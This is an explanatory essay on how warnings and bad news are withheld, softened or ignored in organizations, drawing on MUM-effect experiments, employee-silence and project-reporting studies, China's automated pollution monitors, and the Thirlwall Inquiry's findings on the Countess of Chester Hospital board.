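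Dibble objected that Bond and Anderson's participants were strangers, who had little reason to care about each other's feelings. He designed the experiment with 165 pairs to see whether friendship made a difference. Messengers worried about their image should hesitate more with a stranger, while those who wanted to spare the other person should hesitate more with a friend. Messengers took 143 seconds to tell a stranger bad news and 130 seconds to tell a friend, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .13). In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers*, Dibble and Levine (2013) interpreted the data as more consistent with protecting one's image. Messengers who described themselves as more empathetic also took slightly longer to report the score, which suggests some concern for the other person, although this connection was weak.

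Friends also sometimes teased each other when delivering bad news, which strangers seldom did. About 36% of messengers who had a low score to report teased their partner about it, and only four of the teasers were talking to a stranger. The teasing made the news easier to deliver, but a listener could take it to mean that the bad result didn't matter.

People may delay bad news partly out of politeness, since a pause shows that they take it seriously. They may also need time to find the right words. In two experiments with 135 and 138 participants, reported in *Hesitation to Share Bad News*, Dibble, Wisner and colleagues (2015) gave some messengers a script and let others choose their own words. Both experiments supported the politeness explanation, and the second also supported the idea that messengers were planning what to say.

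Dibble came closer to the other side of the dispute in *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (2017). He argued that earlier researchers had treated two questions as one: whether reluctance depends on facing the recipient, and whether messengers are thinking mainly of themselves or of the other person. For example, a messenger might display regret in public for the recipient's sake, or privately fear being blamed.

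Dibble asked 360 students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's final exam score, which decided whether the friend would graduate on time. In the scenario, the friend then asked about the score in person, by text message or by email. Dibble analyzed the answers of the 309 students who could remember how the friend had asked. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average reluctance to share the score was 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. How the friend asked made no reliable difference, though it should have if students were mainly worried about facing the friend.

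Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of being blamed did, with standardized coefficients of .79 and .12. Fear of being judged badly did not reliably improve the prediction. But the three fears tended to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the messenger had little reason to fear blame because he or she had played no part in the friend's failing the exam. An engineer who reports a fault in a part that she designed has much more reason to fear it.

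The experiments also measured different things, as Bond and Anderson timed people's behavior, while the 2017 study recorded how people expected to feel. People may feel reluctant out of kindness and still behave in ways that protect their image. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* also describes an experiment by Sussman and Sproull (1999) in which messengers reported bad news more fully and with less distortion by email than in person. Those messengers were sending the news themselves, whereas Dibble's students were answering a friend's question.

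The Association for Psychological Science's *GM and the Science of Burying Bad News* describes experiments by Angela Legg and Kate Sweeny in which people who had both good and bad news to deliver preferred to start with the good, while recipients overwhelmingly wanted the bad news first. A report that opens with progress and leaves a failed test for the end may therefore suit its writer better than its reader.

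The postcard results suggest that anonymous reporting would not remove all of this reluctance. Finders could mail the cards anonymously, but they still sent on fewer of those with important bad news.

### Messengers are right to expect blame

People dislike those who bring them bad news. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on this. The first used a random draw, for a prize of $2 according to *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019). Participants found a messenger who told them they had lost less likeable, although the messenger had no control over the result. The dislike did not extend to innocent bystanders, and it was distinct from the annoyance of hearing something one disagrees with.

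John and colleagues traced the dislike of people who deliver bad news partly to a wish to make sense of chance events. When something bad happens for no clear reason, the messenger is a convenient explanation. Participants disliked messengers more when the bad news was unexpected, and those who disliked a messenger more were more likely to think the messenger had meant harm. The dislike weakened when participants learned that the messenger had good motives.

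Safety warnings often surprise the leaders who receive them, especially shortly before a launch. The results are also relevant to Morris's model, in which a tester plays down a danger to avoid looking like an alarmist. Believing that the tester means well would soften a boss's dislike, but a boss who suspects alarmism lacks that belief. However, rating a stranger as less likeable has no consequences for that stranger, and these experiments did not measure whether a boss would promote such a person or listen to their next warning.

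### Messages that travel up a hierarchy

The experiments described so far put people of roughly equal rank together, but differences in rank and the direction of the message also matter. In an experiment by Head and colleagues, 35 students played middle managers who had to pass a vice president's budget decisions down to supervisors. When they had to refuse a request, they usually told the supervisor in person, though the researchers had expected them to avoid doing so by sending memos. For a refused pay raise, they chose a meeting about twice as often as a memo or telephone call. They had clear instructions to pass on every decision, and their discomfort seems to have affected how they delivered the news rather than whether they delivered it.

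People can also soften bad news they pass down the hierarchy, even when they deliver it quickly. Cynthia Fisher found in 1979 that superiors gave feedback sooner to subordinates who were doing badly than to those doing well, but inflated the poor ratings.

Much information is lost on its way up. *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* (Barndt, 1981) collected the early experiments. In the best known, by Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts (1974), participants played managers in a personnel department and could send items up, down or sideways. They passed on about 73% of the available information and 72% of the items that independent judges had marked as important. In two experiments by David Boyles and Harvey Wicker (1977), participants acted out research and development projects. Subordinates passed on 54% of all the information and 63% of the important items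 in the first experiment, and 65% and 77% in the second.

At O'Reilly and Roberts's rate of 72%, only 37% of the important items would get past three managers in a row. These percentages don't directly measure how often people withhold warnings, because they include good news as well as bad and a busy superior needs subordinates to leave some things out. But O'Reilly found in 1978 that people were biased against sending unfavorable information upward even when it was important and they trusted their superior.

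Trust still had the most consistent effect. In O'Reilly and Roberts's work and in later studies, subordinates who trusted their superior reported more openly and completely. The superior's influence over a subordinate's career seemed to matter much less. Evidence about the subordinate's own ambition is mixed. John Athanassiades (1973) studied two occupational groups and found that people distorted their reports more if they had a stronger drive to rise or felt insecure, and less if they had more freedom in their work. O'Reilly found only weak signs that ambition had an effect and concluded that it mattered little.

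In earlier experiments with artificial hierarchies, Harold Kelley (1951) and Arthur Cohen (1958) both found that people in low positions with no chance of moving up sent more messages unrelated to the task. A superior can therefore miss a warning among irrelevant messages from people with nothing to gain by keeping to the point. Someone hoping for promotion may write a shorter report that leaves the warning out.

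Herbert Simon, the economist and organization theorist, listed three cases in which subordinates have good reason to pass on bad news: when reporting it will not hurt them, when the superior will find out anyway, and when the superior would be embarrassed in front of his own superiors for not knowing it. A rare fault may meet none of these conditions. It may never show itself, and the superior's own boss may not know enough to ask about it.

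### Why the same warning can grow among equals

Warnings can become distorted as people of equal rank pass them on. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd and colleagues gave the first person in each ten-person chain information on the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent, which each person then relayed to the next. The messages grew shorter, less accurate, and more different from chain to chain. People's sense of how dangerous the substance was got passed on more accurately than the facts, because they adjusted each message to fit what they already believed. In computer simulations based on this behavior, small biases became more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

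In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave the first person in each chain balanced information about either a dreaded subject or a less worrying one. Messages contained more negative statements the further they traveled along the chain, especially when the subject was a dreaded one. Giving some participants the original information again did little to restore the balance.

The recipients were in a different position from Glenn Lester, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the MUM effect. The antibacterial agent concerned the listener no more than the speaker, so the listener, like the bystander in the 1972 experiment, was someone people will readily tell bad news. Research on rumors has also found people less reluctant to spread bad news. *Bad News Transmission as a Function of the Definitiveness of Consequences* (Weenig, Groenenboom and Wilke, 2001) linked the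 difference to how definite the consequences are and to the relationship between the two people.

People who pass a frightening story to a colleague are also unlikely to have to act on it. A tester who tells the vice president the same story may have to defend the evidence, explain why nobody found the fault sooner and work through the weekend to fix it. The vice president may also have to delay a launch she has already announced.

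People tend to fit messages to their existing beliefs, which can make a warning more alarming or less. Ten people who distrust a chemical will make a message about it more alarming. In the same way, a chain of managers who expect a launch to go well could make a warning milder, even if none of them feared the boss. This is an inference from two sets of experiments that used different news and different tasks. If it is right, a leader may hear an exaggerated rumor and read a softened official report about the same fault. She would probably trust the report because it looks more careful.

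### From students to engineers

The typical participant in these experiments was a student of about 20, talking to a friend or stranger about a test score or a telephone call. None of the recipients could fire the messenger, and most messengers would never have to bring the same person bad news again. The messengers in Dibble's timed experiments eventually had to report the score, so those experiments measure hesitation and cannot show how often people keep quiet for good. The students in his 2017 study were free to keep quiet, but they were only imagining the situation. A delay of two seconds in a laboratory doesn't show how long people in a company would delay bad news.

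The news was also clear. Participants knew whether the score was 30 or 85, while an engineer may be unsure whether three failures in ten trials mean anything. That doubt gives the engineer a respectable reason to delay reporting. Some messengers attacked the test when the score was low, which suggests that people will use such a reason. In this respect, the experiments may understate the problem in companies.

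Laboratory experiments could also overstate the distortion, since engineers, unlike students, have a professional duty to report faults. Head and colleagues found that participants who were given a managerial role and told to pass on the news did so face to face. But duty does not always make people frank. Sweeny and Shepperd, in *Being the Best Bearer of Bad Tidings*, cite a study in which 40% of physicians admitted giving patients inaccurate estimates of how long they would live, mostly too optimistic. Delivering bad news was part of these physicians' job, and their patients had no power over their careers.

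## Surveys and records from working organizations

Much of the evidence from workplaces consists of admissions like the physicians', in which employees tell researchers from memory what they have kept from their bosses. A few studies have compared what people reported with a separate record of what happened.

### What employees admit to withholding

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries, recruited through part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with their superiors. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up, and roughly a quarter could do so only with certain people or about certain subjects.

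People most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Thirty-five percent had kept quiet about problems with how the organization worked and ideas for improving it, which is the category closest to a safety warning. One man at a non-profit organization said staff generally didn't tell project directors about "holes in the research process". The 85% figure overstates how many people hide faults, because it also includes people who kept quiet about their pay or careers.

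| What stopped people from speaking up | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| They were too junior or inexperienced | 32.5% |
| Others would see them as troublemakers or complainers | 30% |
| The organization was closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| They would damage relationships they relied on | 27.5% |
| It would change nothing | 25% |
| They might lose their job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| It would hurt or embarrass somebody else | 20% |
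| Their immediate boss was unsupportive | 20% |

Fewer than a quarter of the employees interviewed mentioned retaliation, so a guarantee that nobody will lose their job for speaking up would not address most of the reasons for staying silent. The interviews also give some support to both sides of the laboratory dispute about motives. More employees worried about their own image, but a fifth wanted to protect someone else.

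Milliken and colleagues suggested that people fear a label such as "troublemaker" so much because it changes how coworkers treat them. Coworkers hear even an innocent question from the labeled person as an attempt to cause trouble. They also stop sharing information with that person, who then finds it harder to do the job well. The tester in Morris's model had only his boss's trust to lose, but these employees also feared losing their coworkers' help.

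Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. A chief executive therefore cannot assume that she will hear about a fault just because ten people know about it. Employees also learned from what happened to others. One woman at a financial firm said nothing because she knew that a colleague had already complained to the boss and received a harsh answer.

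These interviews show that silence is common, but not how often each person keeps quiet, because someone who held back once in ten years counts the same as someone who does it every week. The sample was also small, and its members had volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors. Still, *Ignoring bad news* (2015), a research review by the consulting firm Deloitte, cites a similar figure, with 70% of employees in various industries admitting that they kept quiet about issues that might harm performance.

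Elizabeth Morrison later ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. Feeling powerless was a key reason employees stayed silent, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. The effect was much weaker when employees thought their supervisor was open to suggestions, according to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*

*Can we talk?* (Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues, 2021) surveyed staff of a large healthcare organization over three weeks about the MUM effect between subordinates and their supervisors, which it defines to include silence and vague reports that leave out the "dirty details". Employees who had a good relationship with their boss said they felt more empowered and withheld less, especially where there was less emphasis on the bottom line. This fits the finding that trust makes people more candid.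 But employees were describing their own candor, and those who like their boss may want to believe they are honest with them.

### Whether supportive bosses hear about problems

For *Types of Upward Communication and Organizational Characteristics in Japanese Firms* (2013), Kato, Numagami and colleagues collected 874 survey responses in 2009 from 137 business units in 21 large Japanese firms. On average, middle managers estimated that the head of their unit knew about 73% of the bad operational news that the head ought to know. They also estimated that, on average, about 51% of their own information about the unit's strategic direction reached the head.

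The researchers then looked for features of the units that were associated with higher percentages. Heads who were more willing to listen to subordinates received more strategic ideas. With the other features held constant, a head one standard deviation above average in willingness to listen was 0.17 standard deviations above average in ideas received. For operational problems, the figure was 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. Willingness to listen correlated weakly with hearing about problems (0.18), but this correlation faded once the researchers allowed for other differences between units, including the head's influence.

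Heads were more likely to know about problems if they had more influence over top management, other departments, suppliers and customers, or if their units relied heavily on a formal plan. Managers who knew more senior people in the unit personally thought less bad news got through. Kato and colleagues had expected these informal contacts to help, but suggested that they may complicate the route a message takes.

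Their explanation is that managers volunteer ideas but need some pressure to report problems. If so, an open-door policy may bring in proposals for new products but few reports of failed tests. This need not contradict the finding that an open supervisor reduces silence, because the two studies measured different things. A formal plan can show the head that a unit has missed its targets even if nobody in the unit feels free to speak.

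The number of people between a manager and the head made no reliable difference to how many problems reached the head either, although fewer ideas got through when there were more people. This is weak evidence against the idea that warnings fade at every level, because there were on average only about 1.5 people in between. Managers also had to guess what the head knew, and those in the same unit often disagreed. Because the survey took place at one time, it cannot show whether influential heads hear about more problems or whether hearing about problems helps heads become influential.

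### Status reports on software projects

Software projects are easier to study than most work because managers regularly report to senior executives on whether a project is on schedule. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) examined the records of 56 experienced project managers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, the managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time, and optimistic bias was more than twice as common as pessimistic bias. More than 40% of reports therefore made a project look better than the manager thought it was, and fewer than 20% made it look worse.

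An honest manager can still report the wrong status by misjudging the project. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) calls this error and separates it from bias, which is reporting a project as better than one believes it to be. In its model, error and bias together can make the reported status very different from the true one, and the size of the gap depends heavily on bias.

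If managers recognized 70% of failing projects and admitted the failure in 60% of those cases, executives would learn of 42% of failing projects (0.7 × 0.6). Even if every manager were completely honest, executives would learn of only 70%. Snow and his colleagues concluded that pessimists give the most accurate reports, because their pessimism tends to offset their errors.

To find out what predicts biased reporting, Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009) surveyed 561 project managers about their dealings with the executive in charge of a recent project. Managers gave rosier reports when the executive had more power over their careers. They distorted less when they trusted the executive and thought the executive communicated well with them.

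Trust also made people more candid in the laboratory, but the superior's power over careers seemed to matter much less there, probably because nobody had a real career to lose. The Japanese survey found that influential heads heard more about problems, which need not conflict with what Iacovou and his colleagues found about power, because a boss can have a lot of the power measured in one study and little of that measured in the other. The Japanese survey measured whether a boss could get things done outside the unit, while Iacovou and his colleagues measured whether a boss could harm the person reporting.

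Other studies described in MIT Sloan Management Review found further reasons for bias:

- Project managers were less willing to tell the truth about a project that a senior manager had thought up and repeatedly championed. One interviewee called it "career suicide".
- Employees were less likely to report a potential problem if they thought it was their own fault, or if they thought there was still time to fix it.
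- In a survey of about 250 people working on state government projects, those with higher career ambitions or a greater appetite for risk were more likely to misreport. So were those whose workplace encouraged self-interest over following rules.
- Americans were more willing to report bad news when they could blame an outside supplier, but South Koreans were not.

The belief that there is still time to fix a problem is especially relevant to safety. The person who holds it may be honest and unafraid, and may even be right, but if the repair fails, the executive learns about the problem late, with less time to try anything else. Possible harm to customers can encourage reporting. People with a stronger sense of personal morality were more willing to report bad news when a defective product could hurt others.

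Outside checks have had mixed results. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 information systems professionals in government agencies, found more bias in large and important projects and in those that lacked controls. Among state government managers who reported to an oversight board, Keil and his colleagues found several cases in which audits made reporting worse. Staff tried to keep auditors from learning a project's true status. The auditors decided that the staff were incompetent or deceptive and examined them more closely, which led the staff to hide more. These cases don't show how common this cycle is.

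### Managers who hear a warning and ignore it

Executives may also get an accurate report and set it aside. HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, had serious problems when it opened on October 1, 2013. An outside consulting firm had warned of many of them in late March, and press reports said that some senior White House officials learned of the findings in April. Yet some lawmakers said that Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track. Silence among lower-level staff cannot explain this, because the warning had already reached people near the top, though whoever reassured Congress may not have heard it.

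Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) gave 60 students a negative report about a project and information about its author, and asked them to evaluate the report. The students found the report less relevant when its author was less credible, which made them more likely to ignore it.

A later experiment, which Deloitte describes, put 105 undergraduates in charge of an imaginary software project at a regional bank. The development team told them that the system was ready, but one member of the IT department wanted more rigorous testing to avoid a disaster. The experimenters varied whether this person was an auditor, whose job was to report problems, or the leader of another project, and whether the person was a respected expert. Students were more likely to ignore someone who was neither an auditor nor a respected expert. Women were less likely than men to ignore the warning, apparently because they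 saw more risk and were less willing to take risks.

The students were not necessarily wrong to doubt a lone critic with no special expertise when a whole team disagreed. But they responded differently to the same warning depending on who gave it. In the invented company, the chief executive might ignore a warning from a tester but act on the same warning if the head of testing signed it. Passing a warning through managers can therefore help people take it seriously, even though each manager may soften it.

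Auditors, whose official role is to report problems, told Keil and Robey that executives often played down the problems they reported or ignored the reports altogether. In an in-depth study of three failed Canadian projects, an employee said that many managers would not accept how serious the problems were, because the project's prominence created great pressure to continue.

These accounts come from people whose warnings went unheeded on projects that later ran into trouble, so they leave out warnings that managers were right to ignore. But ignoring a warning can discourage the next one, even if the manager was right. A quarter of the employees in the 2003 interviews had kept quiet partly because they expected speaking up to change nothing. A man in the entertainment industry asked, "If they are not hearing – how hard do you push?"

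### Replacing officials with machines: air pollution in China

The percentages in these studies cannot be compared directly. The 85% is the share of people who have ever kept quiet, the 60% refers to slanted reports, and the 73% is managers' guess at how much their boss knows. None of them measures how far the information at the top was from the truth. To measure that, researchers need a second measurement of the same thing that the people reporting cannot change.

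China's central government depended on local authorities for its air pollution figures. In 2012 it announced a system of automatic monitors that sent readings in real time to the central government and the public. According to *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China*, local authorities could no longer choose to report only the less polluted days or times with these monitors in place.

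Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used news reports to find the exact day on which each of 123 cities switched to automated monitoring. They then compared the levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across) reported by 654 monitoring stations before and after the switch. Reported levels rose 35% immediately and stayed higher.

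For every 100 units of pollution the machines recorded, the earlier figures would have shown about 74 (100 ÷ 1.35). The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) gives the average increase across cities as 28.2 micrograms per cubic meter, roughly 30% of the average level after the switch. By either calculation, the earlier figures left out between a quarter and a third of the pollution.

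Pollution changes with the weather, the season and the economy, so a simple comparison of one year with the next could mistake dirtier air for an effect of the new monitors. Greenstone and his colleagues used regression discontinuity, which estimates the trend on each side of a date and measures the gap between the two trends on that date. A seasonal rise would appear as a slope, not a sudden gap. A cold spell or a burst of industrial activity could cause a gap in one city, but the cities did not all switch on the same day, and such an event would be unlikely to arrive in each of them just as its monitors did. A few days of bad weather would not explain a lasting increase either.

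Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The estimated change was positive in more than 70% of the 123 cities, and the increase was statistically significant in 33. If nothing had changed, about three cities would have shown a significant increase by chance at the usual 95% confidence level. The increases were too widespread for a few dishonest cities to account for the average.

It is harder to rule out that the new equipment simply gave higher readings than whatever it replaced. The equipment and the reporting arrangements changed on the same day, so their effects can't be separated by timing alone. If the equipment explained everything, the figures should have risen by similar amounts everywhere, and they did not. But cities also differ because of local conditions and ordinary noise, so some of the 35% could still come from the equipment.

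Online searches for face masks and air filters, which strongly predict purchases, rose after the switch. Some people may have searched because the program itself attracted attention, but the increase suggests that many had underestimated the pollution and protected themselves too little. If residents had already added a third to the official figures, like the rational boss in the economic models, they would have learned little from the new readings.

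The central government may have been more suspicious of the reports than the public was, since it ordered the monitors. The 35% therefore measures how far the reports understated pollution, and national leaders may have believed something closer to the truth. It also combines the effects of every step from sampling the air to publishing the figure, so it cannot show how much each official changed the figure or whether anyone lied outright.

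Machines could replace the officials' reports because a PM10 reading is a number that needs no interpretation on its way up. In the invented company, software could send "3 of 10" straight to the chief executive, so nobody could change it to "some failures". Someone would still have to judge whether ten trials were enough and whether the failures mattered, and that judgment could be too optimistic.

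## Hospital boards that seek reassurance and boards that look for problems

China's central government could replace its officials' pollution reports with readings from monitors, but a hospital board cannot get most of what it needs to know that way. No monitor shows that the doctors on a ward have begun to suspect a colleague. Board members learn such things only if they ask or somebody tells them.

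Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues distinguished comfort-seeking from problem-sensing in a 2014 study of the English National Health Service (NHS), published in BMJ Quality and Safety. Suppose two hospital boards receive the same page of figures, on which the death rate looks normal. A comfort-seeking board thanks the executives and moves on. Members of a problem-sensing board ask who classified the deaths and whether the doctors who treated the patients agree, and some of them go to the ward to find out. More data would not necessarily change the comfort-seeking board's behavior, because a thick file of figures can itself reassure members that somebody is checking everything.

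The board of an NHS hospital trust combines executives, who run the hospital, with a chair and non-executive directors from outside, who are supposed to question them. Ham (2026), in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, drew on his years on NHS boards to describe how hard that questioning is. A chair typically works three days a week and the other outsiders three to four days a month, so they rely on the executives for information about the executives' own work. Few of them have clinical training. Yet under the NHS code of governance, the board has "final and definitive responsibility" for failures in care and is expected to pay as much attention to quality as to money.

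Ham also pointed out that two earlier inquiries into failures of care, Kennedy's at Bristol and Robert Francis's at Mid Staffordshire, had criticized boards. Francis reported in 2013, two years before babies began to die unexpectedly at the Countess of Chester Hospital in northern England.

### The convictions behind the Thirlwall Inquiry

The Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report*, which went to Parliament on 15 September 2026, covers events at the Countess of Chester Hospital between 2015 and 2018. The inquiry, chaired by Lady Justice Kathryn Thirlwall, followed the trials of Lucy Letby, a nurse on the hospital's neonatal unit, which cares for newborn babies who need extra care. Juries convicted Letby of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others (Tyler, *The Thirlwall Inquiry Report*).

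According to Axadle's *Inquiry finds some of Letby's murders could have been prevented*, Letby is serving a life sentence and maintains her innocence, and some medical experts have publicly challenged the convictions. Her convictions stood in September 2026, but the Criminal Cases Review Commission, the independent body that examines possible miscarriages of justice, was considering her application. Thirlwall took the convictions as given and asked how the hospital had responded to suspicions.

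### How the consultants' concerns reached the executives

In August 2015, a clinician treating a baby known as Baby F dismissed the idea that somebody had deliberately given the child insulin, and nobody told the hospital's managers about the baby's test results. Thirlwall found that contacting the police would have been unavoidable if staff had acted on those results, according to The Journal's *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*. She also found that suspicions grew clearer after another baby died in October, and that the hospital should have removed Letby from the unit then.

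The hospital's formal reporting system did little to make up for this silence. Staff left sudden deteriorations in babies' conditions unrecorded and graded deaths as less serious than they were, according to Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report*, a law firm's summary. People further up have little reason to ask about a death that was graded low, and no reason to ask about a collapse that was never recorded. The unit could therefore look safer than it was without anyone altering a report.

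Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report* quotes Thirlwall as writing that the department responsible for risk and patient safety "failed in its fundamental task". The hospital did not record the deaths in its risk register, the list of dangers that managers are supposed to track, until July 2016, about a year after the problem became apparent. That entry scored the risk to the hospital's reputation above the risk to patients.

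Senior managers heard the concerns in person in May 2016, at a meeting about the unit's high death rate and the repeated presence of one nurse, Letby. Nobody at the meeting considered safeguarding, the steps a hospital must take to protect patients from possible abuse. Letby stayed on the unit, and two more babies died in June. Thirlwall concluded that they "should not have died."

This looks like the deaf effect, but the managers were also hearing the opposite from senior nurses, who never accepted that the consultants might be right. The managers also had some reason for doubt, because one nurse's presence at many deaths can be a coincidence, particularly if she works a lot of shifts.

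Thirlwall answered that the managers did not have to decide who was right. She held that safeguarding begins with a suspicion and does not require colleagues to be sure of guilt. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends a one-page protocol for the whole NHS, under which managers must act at once on any suspicion of deliberate harm that staff raise in good faith, whether or not the managers believe it. Managers may do nothing only if the concern is obviously irrational or malicious, and they must record how they reached that view.

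Such a rule would stop managers from using their own disbelief as a reason to wait, and it would give investigators a dated record of what each manager thought. But hospitals would move some innocent staff away from patients, and doctors may take longer to voice a suspicion if they know that any suspicion will get a colleague removed at once.

### What the board was told

For most of the period, the board's members lacked the basic figures. They did not routinely receive information about neonatal deaths in 2015 and 2016, which Thirlwall called "a failing of the governance process." The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37* describes a board whose outside members included accountants and businesspeople, and a hospital whose annual reports strongly emphasized finance.

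Ham objected that this is too lenient on the board. A board decides which figures it sees every month, so one that regularly reviews the accounts but not the deaths of babies has made a choice, even if nobody remembers making it. He called it strange that Thirlwall described failures of governance in detail and proposed tougher rules for managers, but did not hold the board responsible.

His objection is stronger for the period after the board learned of the concerns. When the board held an extraordinary meeting in July 2016, the consultants had voiced their concerns about Letby and the cause of the deaths was uncertain. According to Ham, the board seems to have accepted the steps the executives had taken or proposed. One non-executive director, a former chief executive of a local authority, disagreed. He told the nursing director that Letby would be a risk to patients even if she worked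 under supervision, and kept the chair informed as he pursued the matter. Other members appear to have agreed with the chair that the executives had done enough and that the hospital did not yet need to involve the police.

By then, directors had been told at least about the suspicion. Ham mentions no clinical background for the dissenting director, who still identified the question that mattered to patients by going to an executive in person instead of relying on the board's papers.

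That month the hospital moved Letby to administrative work and began a series of reviews. Thirlwall found that neither the internal nor the external reviews addressed whether anybody was deliberately harming babies. Reviewers who are not asked about deliberate harm are unlikely to find it, so such reviews, like a thick file of figures, can reassure a board without showing that patients are safe. Board members could easily have taken the hospital's reviews as evidence of safety, since outside experts had looked at the unit and had not reported a crime.

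The board's quality and safety committee then received a misleading account of one of the reviews. The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, the professional body for children's doctors, had examined the unit and called for an investigation of Letby. On 19 September 2016 Ian Harvey, a senior executive, told the committee that the College "had not raised any immediate concerns", according to the BBC's *Letby hospital boss accepts 'big personal failure'*. Sir Duncan Nichol, who chaired the hospital's board at the time, told the inquiry that this was not accurate. The committee heard about the review but not its most serious recommendation. Harvey's words alone don't show whether he meant to mislead the committee.

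The delay also meant that Letby might return to the ward. By early 2017 she had won a formal grievance and was exploring a return to clinical work, according to Patient Safety Learning. The chief executive, Tony Chambers, had asked the consultants to attend mediation with her. Their warning had become a dispute between colleagues, and they were expected to make peace with the person they had warned about.

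The hospital contacted the police in May 2017, after the board had taken advice from a criminal barrister. This was about a year after the managers' meeting and ten months after the extraordinary board meeting. Thirlwall found that senior managers' concern for the hospital's reputation had contributed to the delay. Parents learned of the suspicions only in July 2018, after the police had arrested Letby.

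### The managers' replies

Lawyers for four former executive directors asked Thirlwall to pause the inquiry while the case against Letby was under review (headlines in HSJ's *All COUNTESS OF CHESTER HOSPITAL NHS FOUNDATION TRUST articles*). She refused, saying that the hospital had failed to safeguard patients whether or not Letby was guilty.

Chambers had faced criticism for how he treated the paediatricians, but Sir Duncan said in his evidence that he did not think Chambers's conduct was bad enough to fail the "fit and proper person" test that NHS directors must meet.

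In September 2026 the police were also investigating possible corporate manslaughter at the hospital. They had arrested three former senior managers on suspicion of gross negligence manslaughter, and all three remained under investigation. They also suspected one of the three of perverting the course of justice.

The executives' request for a pause raises the reasonable question of how much of Thirlwall's criticism would survive if a court overturned the convictions. Her conclusion that earlier action would have saved some babies depends on Letby having harmed them. LBC's *Three babies murdered by Lucy Letby could have been saved* puts the number of preventable deaths at three, which also depends on Letby's guilt.

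Other findings do not depend on Letby's guilt. Whatever killed the babies, directors needed to know that more of them were dying, and the committee needed an accurate account of what the Royal College had recommended. If the deaths had come from infection or poor medical care, under-graded incidents and a late entry in the risk register would have hidden those causes too. The managers' decision not to act on the consultants' suspicion is harder to classify. Thirlwall judged it wrong whatever the truth about Letby, but the consequences that make it look so serious depend on the convictions being right.

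### Whether boards that look for problems have safer hospitals

The Chester board is easy to call comfort-seeking now that its members' decisions are well known. To show that problem-sensing makes hospitals safer, researchers would also need to know how boards behave in hospitals where nothing went wrong.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 hospital boards seek comfort and 40 look for problems, but the difference has no effect and 5% of each group have a disaster. Three disasters would then happen under comfort-seeking boards and two under problem-sensing ones. Inquiries into all five would find comfort-seeking in three of them, and it would look like a cause. People who know that a disaster happened also tend to read the earlier documents differently. If investigators described the other two boards as complacent too, every disaster would seem to have happened under a comfort-seeking board.

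Calling a board comfort-seeking can also hide disagreement among its members. At the Countess of Chester, one director looked for problems while most of his colleagues accepted the executives' assurances. From the July 2016 decision alone, a researcher would call the board comfort-seeking, but might hesitate after reading that director's questions.

A fairer test would rate boards from their minutes and observed meetings before anyone knew the outcomes, and then compare how patients fared. Researchers could not simply count reported incidents, because a hospital whose board encourages staff to report every collapse may, like the Chinese cities with new pollution monitors, seem to get worse when only its reporting has improved. The neonatal unit at Chester looked safer on paper partly because staff had left collapses out. Deaths are harder to leave out, but they are rare on any one unit and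 depend on how ill the patients were when they arrived.

Thirlwall reviewed three decades of recommendations from NHS inquiries and found that the NHS had not implemented most of them. A hospital that failed after an inquiry may therefore never have tried what the inquiry proposed, so the series of inquiries is not a test of their advice either.

Her own recommendations would make boards less dependent on their directors' curiosity. By 31 March 2027 every hospital trust must have a way for its board to monitor all deaths of babies and children, and a predetermined route for reporting worrying patterns in the data to senior management. Each neonatal unit must also name someone to enter its data at least weekly, report to the board at least every six months, and tell the board immediately if the data show a need for urgent action.

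The six-month interval would have been too long at Chester. The first of the seven deaths for which juries convicted Letby came in June 2015, and five had occurred by the end of October. A first scheduled report in December would have reached the board too late to protect any of those five babies. Only the urgent report could have arrived in time, and somebody in the hospital would first have had to recognize that the deaths were unusual. Under the proposal, the person who reports to the board need not be a clinician but must be able to discuss the figures with the unit's doctors and nurses.

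Thirlwall also wants board members to have safeguarding training, including in how to handle suspicions about staff. Ham would go further and have non-executive directors visit the services they are responsible for, make themselves available to staff, and keep asking questions until they get a satisfactory answer. The directors of the Post Office, or of an AI company, could do the same, since they too get most of their information from the executives they oversee. But visits help only if staff are willing to talk. In the 2025 NHS staff survey, the score for how free people felt to speak up was at a five-year low. Many of the guardians hospitals appoint to help staff speak up also lacked enough protected time for the job.

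## How uncertainty disappears when findings are summarized

The quality committee at the Countess of Chester learned that the Royal College had reviewed the neonatal unit, but not what the College had recommended. A summary can leave out something just as important even when everyone who works on it is careful and honest. In the invented company, the words "we do not know why" disappeared through what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958; 2nd ed. 1993). The loss grows when the next person treats the bare conclusion as a fact and builds on it.

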